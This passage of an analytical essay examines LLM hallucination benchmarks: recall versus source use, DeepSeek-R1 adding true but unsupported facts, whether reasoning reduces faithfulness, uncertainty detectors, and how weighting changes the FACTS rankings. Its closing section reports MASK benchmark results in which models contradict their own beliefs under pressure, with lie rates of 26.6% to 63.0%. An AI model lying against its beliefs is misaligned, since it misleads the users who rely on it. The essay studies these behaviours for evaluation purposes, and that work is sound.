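The second model could recall almost nothing, but it answered slightly better from a text. The other pairs show the same pattern. Other ways of disrupting the training text, such as masking random words or shuffling names, helped only a little.

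The experiment also shows how a difference in training can weaken a correlation. Across the five models trained on 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, the LAMA rankings with and without a supplied text are identical (rho = 1). Adding their five counterparts trained on text without names lowers rho to 0.18. (Both values are new calculations from the published scores.) If commercial developers differ in how much they train models to rely on recall or on the source, their models could produce the same kind of disagreement.

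The experiment shows that good source use doesn't require much stored knowledge, but it can't show that knowledge makes a leading commercial model less faithful. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and each received extra training on every benchmark. The collapse in recall was also partly built into the test, because the researchers replaced names in the questions too, and no model could recall facts about a placeholder such as PERSON184. However, Cohen and colleagues report similar trends when they varied how and when they removed names.

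Cohen and colleagues also trained models to admit ignorance by replacing their wrong answers with "I don't know the answer" and training them again. After this training, 52.7% of the ordinary models' attempted answers were correct on average, compared with 41.6% when a cutoff on the model's confidence decided whether to answer. But the retrained models answered fewer questions correctly overall. Developers can therefore change how a model handles its limits without teaching it new facts, but the model then leaves some of what it knows unused.

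### Finding and attributing sources

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave one matched pair of models the option to search Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the model trained without names searched 56% of the time and the ordinary model 41%. It also gave unsupported answers less often (13.2% compared with 21.5%). Less knowledge seems to have led to more searching. But a model that can recall almost nothing should search nearly every time, so it still didn't detect gaps in its knowledge very well.

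That experiment involved no citations. The best evidence on citations is Fan and colleagues' finding that search nearly eliminated GPT-5.2's fabricated references but not its misuse of real sources. Finding a source and representing it correctly may therefore be separate abilities, and the second could be the same ability as source restraint. No study has yet tested enough models on both tasks to tell.

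### When a true addition counts as a hallucination

DeepSeek-R1 shows how knowledge can make a model do worse on a grounded test. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1 on the company's original articles in early 2025, against 3.9% for V3, its predecessor without reasoning training. A typical R1 summary was nearly as faithful as a V3 one, with median scores of 0.91 and 0.93 from Vectara's classifier, HHEM, so the higher rate came from a minority of summaries.

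Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, suggests that R1 was "overhelping", or adding relevant facts that the text didn't contain. For example, R1 called the television programme *Weekly Idol* a South Korean show, which is true, but the text didn't mention the country. In a police report about an "elaborate grow house", it changed "plants" to cannabis.

Five annotators checked 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. They called a hallucination benign if common knowledge or logic supported it and a reader would accept it.

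| Model | No hallucination | Benign hallucination | Other hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31 | 7 | 12 |

Benign additions account for nearly all of the difference between R1 and V3. The two models wrote almost the same number of summaries with more serious errors. Because HHEM's disagreements determined the sample, these counts can't be converted into rates for the full leaderboard, and Vectara acknowledges that the selection may have inflated the benign share. The counts still suggest that R1 would be much closer to V3 if the definition of hallucination allowed true additions. In the worked model, a test that penalizes true additions would give knowledge a negative weight, since a language model can't add a fact it doesn't know.

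The grader matters for the same reason. Vectara also scored the summaries with pairs of judge models, following Google's FACTS method. R1 still did worse, but by only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points (for example, 4.4% against 3.0%). With about 1,000 articles, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

Vectara argues that its own product, HHEM, is the better grader because judge models miss benign additions. A judge model given the FACTS instructions agreed with the annotators on only 17% of the R1 summaries, while HHEM agreed on 88%. This is weak evidence for HHEM, because a grader that flagged every R1 summary in that sample would have agreed on 92%, and because Vectara sells hallucination detection.

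To investigate the cause, Vectara also gave R1's written reasoning to V3 and asked V3 to write the summary. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly below its usual 3.9%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%. Since R1's reasoning didn't make V3 hallucinate more, the problem probably lies in how R1 turns its reasoning into a summary. Vectara speculates that this comes from R1's training.

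### Does reasoning training make models less faithful?

Researchers dispute whether reasoning makes models less faithful. In Vectara's early-2025 results, all four reasoning models had higher hallucination rates than their counterparts without reasoning. Alibaba's QwQ had a rate of 16.1%, compared with 3.0% for a Qwen model without reasoning. Two of the other gaps were below one point, and one of those changed direction with the grader. HHEM ranked OpenAI's o1 below GPT-4o (2.4% against 1.5%), while every pair of judge models ranked it above. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning was the cause of lower faithfulness.

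Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, reached nearly the opposite result. They compared OpenAI's reasoning models with GPT-4.1, which they ran with a plain prompt and with eight prompting strategies meant to encourage reasoning. GPT-5 wrote the most faithful summaries on average, and o1 and o3 also did better than GPT-4.1 did with the reasoning prompts. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 kept up with the reasoning models only on short texts.

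| | Vectara | Yuan and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Four reasoning models and their counterparts | o1, o3 and GPT-5 against GPT-4.1 |
| Texts | About 1,000 mostly short articles | 100 items from each of eight datasets, including dialogues, novels and scientific papers |
| Main graders | HHEM | SummaC, AlignScore and human ratings |
| Measure | Share of summaries below a cutoff | Average score |

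A model that is usually faithful but sometimes adds a fact, as R1 seems to be, does worse when models are ranked by their share of failed summaries than when they are ranked by average score. The graders also differ in which summaries they score highly. Yuan and Zhang found that summaries with more rewording tended to get lower SummaC scores, and the reasoning models stayed relatively close to the source's wording. But human raters also judged GPT-5 the most faithful of the five systems they saw, giving it 4.42 on a scale that appears to run to 5, so the automatic graders alone don't explain its lead.

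Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and differs from it in many other ways. o3 ranked below GPT-4.1 on FACTS Grounding, but that benchmark also marks vague answers as failures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect either.

Changing how long a single model reasons is a cleaner test, though it can't show whether reasoning training reduces faithfulness. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high, its faithfulness scores fell on all three datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were mixed. On scientific papers, its AlignScore was 0.88 without reasoning, 0.98 with a small reasoning budget and 0.75 with a large one, but its SummaC score was highest with the large budget. More reasoning can evidently reduce faithfulness in some models and tasks.

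Step-by-step prompts also had conflicting effects, making V3 more faithful by Vectara's measure but GPT-4.1 less faithful by AlignScore. A convincing test would compare two copies of the same base model, one given reasoning training and the other an equal amount of ordinary training, with humans grading the summaries from both.

### Do the two kinds of error have different internal causes?

If recalling facts and keeping to a source are separate abilities, a failure of one might leave different traces inside a model than a failure of the other. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) looked for such traces in six open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters.

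One group of methods asks a model the same question ten times and measures how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy, for example, groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

entropy = −sum of p × log(p),

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different ones give about 2.3. This works when a model is guessing, because it might give a museum's founding year as 1962, then 1971, then 1958.

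Another group uses attention weights, numbers inside the model that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The version that Hajji and colleagues designed for supplied texts tracks a confidence value c for each token t:

c(t) = α × p(t) + (1 − α) × a(t) × c(t − 1)

Here p(t) is the probability the model gave the token, a(t) is its average attention to the input, and α sets the balance between them. Confidence drops if the model's attention to the input is low.

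Semantic entropy was the best method for detecting closed-book errors but did poorly on errors against a supplied text. On passages that contradict themselves, its AUC for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.47, where guessing would give 0.5, while the attention method reached 0.72. The models apparently gave much the same wrong answer each time, so there was little variation to detect.

This is some evidence that the two kinds of error behave differently, and it fits the idea that one is a guess and the other a steady misreading. It is much weaker evidence about what causes them. The original attention method, which uses only attention to the previous token, scored 0.71 on the same passages, so looking at the source added almost nothing. Hajji and colleagues also tuned α on the benchmarks they used for testing. And passages with contradictions or missing answers are unlike the coherent articles Vectara asks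 models to summarize.

A larger test only partly supports the idea. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 such methods on three older open models. Most worked reasonably well on short closed-book questions but were close to chance on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other grounded answers with human labels. For Llama 2 13B, an attention score did better on RAGTruth, with an AUC of 0.69, but counting tokens reached 0.75. That model's hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of answers to 85% among the longest fifth.

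The order of the methods also changed greatly from one dataset to another, with an average Kendall's tau of only 0.09 to 0.13 for the same model. Three of the four datasets test models without a source, so half of the comparisons behind that average are between two datasets of that kind. The methods therefore seem sensitive to the task in general, not just to whether the model has a source.

Both studies measured signals that accompany errors. To test for causation, researchers would have to change a model's attention to the source and check whether its rate of unsupported claims changes while its closed-book error rate stays the same.

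## Can a single truthfulness ranking be meaningful?

A single ranking can summarize several tests for a stated purpose, but the evidence doesn't support reading it as a measure of truthfulness as one quality. If models differ in several abilities, their order depends on the weight given to each. On the FACTS tests, changing the weights hardly affects which models lead, but it can move a model in the middle of the table by eight places.

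### One trait or a chosen mixture

An overall score can measure a single trait or combine several features. Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt (2022), in *Should indicators be correlated?*, explain the difference for hospital ratings. A trait score, which they call reflective, treats every test as a sign of one underlying property, as when psychologists infer general intelligence from tests of reasoning, knowledge and memory. If the property exists, the tests should agree. A composite score, which they call formative, adds up features that somebody has decided matter, and tests of those features don't have to agree.

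Their example of a composite is the Apgar score for newborns. Soon after birth, a doctor or midwife rates the baby's breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and colour from 0 to 2 and adds up the five ratings. If a baby has a strong heartbeat but poor muscle tone, that is not evidence against the score. Desai and colleagues also mention the Apgar score, as an exception to their method, in which tests with the same label should rank models alike.

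A score that claims to measure a single trait needs convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the trait agree. For a composite score, *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* lists other checks, including whether the parts cover the subject and how much the result changes when one part is missing.

Few leaderboard developers say which claim they are making. Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience each cover one task, so neither claim arises until a reader takes the score as a guide to truthfulness in general. That reading assumes that truthfulness is a single trait that affects a model's performance on every task. Blotenberg and colleagues object to the same inference in medicine, where researchers sometimes judge a whole hospital by its care for a few "tracer" illnesses. The inference works only if the care of every illness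 depends on one underlying quality.

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is openly a composite. Version 5.0 combines nine tests in four categories, with each category worth 25%, according to Raschka's (2026) online gallery of language-model designs. It is less clear whether the FACTS Score is a composite or measures a single trait. Cheng and colleagues describe it as an assessment of a model's "overall factuality", which sounds like a trait. But they also write that the four tests measure different aspects and that "analyzing them separately yields the most complete insight", which fits a composite much better.

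As a trait score, the FACTS average would be weak. If k tests measure one trait and their average correlation is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their combined score:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The six correlations between the FACTS tests average about 0.26, so four tests give a reliability of about 0.58. Another four tests, as different from these as these are from one another, would produce a ranking that correlates with the FACTS ranking at only about 0.58. It would take about 26 such tests to reach a reliability of 0.9. Each FACTS test is far more reliable than 0.58 when only the questions change, but the 0.58 also counts disagreement between kinds of test as error. These figures are rough because there are only 15 models, but a reliability of about 0.58 is far below what a trait score needs.

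### The case for one number

A buyer has to choose one model, even when a leaderboard reports many measures. For hospitals, *Composite measures of quality of health care* argues that a single value helps people compare, rank and select providers. Blotenberg and colleagues point out that policy makers also use quality measures to hold hospitals to account and set payments. A regulator of AI models would face similar decisions.

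Averaging also reduces noise. Kearns argues that even if individual benchmarks are flawed, many separate measurements should give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them. On FACTS, the margins of error for Gemini 3 Pro's four scores range from 1.6 to 3.6 points, while the margin for their average is about 1.2 points. But averaging removes only errors that are unrelated from test to test, not disagreements that arise because the tests measure different things.

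A third argument is that large gaps in capability should show up on most tests, so a summary will at least separate strong models from weak ones. The FACTS scores can be used to check this argument and the main objections to a single ranking, which are that the weights determine the order and that no user faces the average task.

### What different weights do to the FACTS ranking

The FACTS Score suits someone who divides their work equally between supplied documents, questions from memory, web searches and pictures, which hardly anyone does. The table below shows three ways to combine the same four scores. The first is the official average, the second puts 70% of the weight on Grounding and 10% on each other test, and the third leaves out Parametric and averages the other three. The last two columns, and all other reweighting and pair-counting results in this section, are new calculations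 from the published scores. Ranks among the 15 models are in brackets.

| Model | Equal weights | 70% Grounding | Without Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 (1) | 68.9 (2) | 66.3 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 (2) | 69.3 (1) | 61.7 (3) |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 (3) | 66.5 (3) | 63.8 (2) |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 (4) | 54.3 (7) | 51.9 (8) |
| o3 | 52.0 (5) | 42.5 (13) | 50.3 (12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 (8) | 62.1 (4) | 57.0 (5) |
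| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 (12) | 53.4 (8) | 55.9 (6) |

The same three models lead each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtakes Gemini 3 Pro once Grounding has more than about 67% of the weight, but its lead at 70% is 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro stays first no matter which single test is left out.

Below the top three, a model's rank depends heavily on the weights. When Grounding is weighted most heavily, o3 falls from 5th to 13th and Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from 8th to 4th. Similarly, Blotenberg and colleagues cite German research in which changing the indicators moved some hospitals between the top and bottom halves of the ranking.

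Even with equal weights, Parametric influences the official order far more than Search does, because its scores vary about three times as much between models (a standard deviation of 19 points, compared with 7). Averaging each model's four ranks instead of its four scores would make the tests' influence more equal, and would lift GPT-5 mini from 12th to 8th.

### Pairs that no weighting can reverse

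Some comparisons survive any choice of weights. Under a weighted average, the gap between models A and B is

sum of weight × (A's score − B's score), taken over all the tests.

If model A scores higher than model B on every test, A also has the higher weighted average, however the tests are weighted. Ranking only such pairs and leaving the rest unranked gives a partial order.

In 30 of the 105 pairs of models, one model beats the other on all four FACTS tests. (The count would be 31 using the lower of the two Search scores published for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.) Four unrelated rankings would produce about 13 such pairs by chance, and four identical rankings would produce 105. In 20 of the 30 pairs, all four gaps are larger than the margin of error.

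In 30 pairs, one model beats the other on every test. Most of these pairs compare a top-three model with one of the other 12, where the higher-placed model wins on every test in 22 of 36 pairs. Among the other 12 models, one model beats the other on every test in only 8 of 66 pairs. Large gaps in capability therefore show up across the tests, as defenders of a single ranking expect, but the order in the middle of the table depends mostly on the weights.

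The partial order narrows first place further than it seems to. No single model beats GPT-5 on all four tests, because GPT-5 is ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on Grounding (by 0.6 points) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search. Yet no weighting puts GPT-5 first. Take 80% of Gemini 3 Pro's scores and add 20% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

| | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 mixture | 70.0 | 73.8 | 79.8 | 46.3 |
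| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |

The mixture of the two Gemini models scores higher than GPT-5 on every test, so at least one of the two must beat GPT-5 however the tests are weighted. Under any weighting, a Gemini Pro model ranks first among these 15 models on these tests, which Google designed.

### Four ways to report the results

The simplest remedy is to publish the separate scores. Raschka does something similar for the Intelligence Index, giving Mistral Large 4 a total of 26.0 next to 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. Readers lose no information, but they have to weigh the scores themselves, and many will look only at the total.

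A partial order needs no weights, but it leaves 75 of the 105 pairs of models in FACTS unranked. Adding a fifth test could not increase the number of ranked pairs and would probably reduce it.

Rank intervals address a different problem, the false precision of a single rank. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard gives each model a rank of 1 plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. By that rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash would tie with GPT-4.1 for 5th place on the FACTS Score. Counting the models that are clearly worse puts the bottom of its range at 10th. But if Grounding gets 70% of the weight, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks 4th. This is outside the range because the range reflects only uncertainty from the choice of questions and treats the weights as fixed.

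The rule can also give a model a better rank because its score is less certain. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) ranks 5th with a score of 87.9, while a model with a score of 89.7 ranks 7th. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4 is almost five times as wide, so fewer models are clearly above it.

The last remedy is to choose weights to suit a stated use. Avila and colleagues (2015) reviewed scoring methods and concluded that a simple sum suits a trait score but that composites probably need weights, which can come from people's choices, statistics or the researchers' own judgement. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* addresses the objection that a score has no stable meaning if its meaning changes with its weights. It argues that such scores are aggregates tailored to a purpose, so it is no defect that their meaning changes with the purpose. This is a good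 defence of a ranking for contract lawyers, but not of a general ranking of truthfulness, which has no particular purpose.

A single ranking has to use the same tests for every model, however it weights them. Until 2021, the US government's star ratings compared hospitals on different sets of measures, and hospitals that reported more measures were less likely to receive five stars.

Use-based weights are the most helpful of the four options for a buyer, because only they lead to a choice of model. The separate scores should still be available to anyone whose use differs.

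### A contract summarizer, an offline tutor and a research assistant

Three buyers could read the December 2025 FACTS results as follows. The weights are illustrative.

| Use | Weights | First | Second | Third | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract summarizer | Grounding only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69.9 | GPT-5, 69.6 | 2nd |
| Offline tutor | Parametric only | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.2 | Grok 4, 58.6 | 9th |
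| Research assistant | Half Search, half Grounding | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4 | GPT-5, 73.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.1 | 7th |

For contracts, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the natural choice. The next three models, including Gemini 3 Pro in 4th place, score within a point of one another, so it's reasonable to choose among them by price or speed. A law firm should also check a stricter test of unsupported additions, such as Vectara's, because a true statement that isn't in the contract can still mislead a client.

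An AI tutor that answers from memory should lose points for wrong answers, because pupils can't easily spot them. On Parametric, GPT-5 mini made somewhat fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro but got far fewer questions right. GPT-5 mini would score higher only if a wrong answer lost more than ten times the points a right answer gained, and with a penalty that large, a tutor that never answered would outscore both. Gemini 3 Pro is therefore the better tutor under any sensible penalty.

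If "offline" means a school laptop with no internet connection, the table doesn't help, because all 15 models run on their makers' servers. The school would need results for open-weight models small enough to run on the laptop.

The research assistant is the case where the choice of model can depend on how much harm errors do. On Search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly and about 11.8% wrongly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, going by the detailed results, answered 69.8% correctly and only 8.0% wrongly, because it declined far more often. With a penalty of k points per wrong answer, their scores are 83.8 − 11.8k and 69.8 − 8.0k, so Claude scores higher when k is above about 3.7. A penalty of 3.7 suits a user who wants an answer only if the model is at least 79% likely to be right. A newspaper's fact-checking desk might well want that, but someone collecting leads for further reading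 probably wouldn't.

Even then, FACTS Search checks answers but not citations. A researcher who will copy the references needs a test like *HalluHard*, in which a judge opens the cited source.

### Why a truthful model may not be an honest one

Hallucination tests compare a model's answer with facts about the world or with a document, so their scores don't measure honesty, meaning whether the answer matches what the model believes. A test of honesty has to compare the answer with the one the same model gives when it has no reason to mislead.

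*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers first ask the model about the fact neutrally, three times, and add two related questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to state something false, such as having to write a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass. A judge model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The model is counted as lying if its claim under pressure differs from its belief.

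The invented answers below show how honesty and accuracy come apart.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 9% | 9% | No | Yes |
| 9% | 11.4% | No | No |

A hallucination test that graded only the second column would pass the first and last rows and fail both the lie in the second row and the honest mistake in the third.

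Among the ten models in Ren and colleagues' main table, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (rank correlation −0.60, with a 95% interval of about −0.81 to −0.25 by Bonett and Wright's formula).

The scoring may exaggerate the second correlation. MASK doesn't count a lie when a model evades the question or has no consistent belief, so models with unclear beliefs get a higher honesty score, as Scale Labs acknowledges. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, which gives them more chances to lie. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a later experiment with the same method, in which greater scale again didn't guarantee honesty,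 and models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rank in opposite orders on the FACTS and MASK leaderboards, which tested slightly different versions of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro came 2nd on the FACTS Score with 62.1, and Claude 4 Sonnet came 13th with 42.8. On MASK, Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) shares first place with an honesty score of 95.3%, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 ranks 35th with 55.9%. Scale Labs reports that evasive answers and unclear beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of every model's responses. That range is too narrow to explain the 39-point gap on MASK.

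MASK doesn't cover lies of omission, where a model misleads by leaving something out. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, and Ren and colleagues use consistent answers as a working definition of belief. When they labeled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdict agreed in 86.4% of cases. Some prompts, including about half of those about disinformation, explicitly ask for a false position, so a model that complies may be following instructions more than deceiving anyone. A low MASK score is therefore a warning that a model may write falsehoods when someone wants them, but it is poor evidence of how often the model will mislead a user who simply asks a question.
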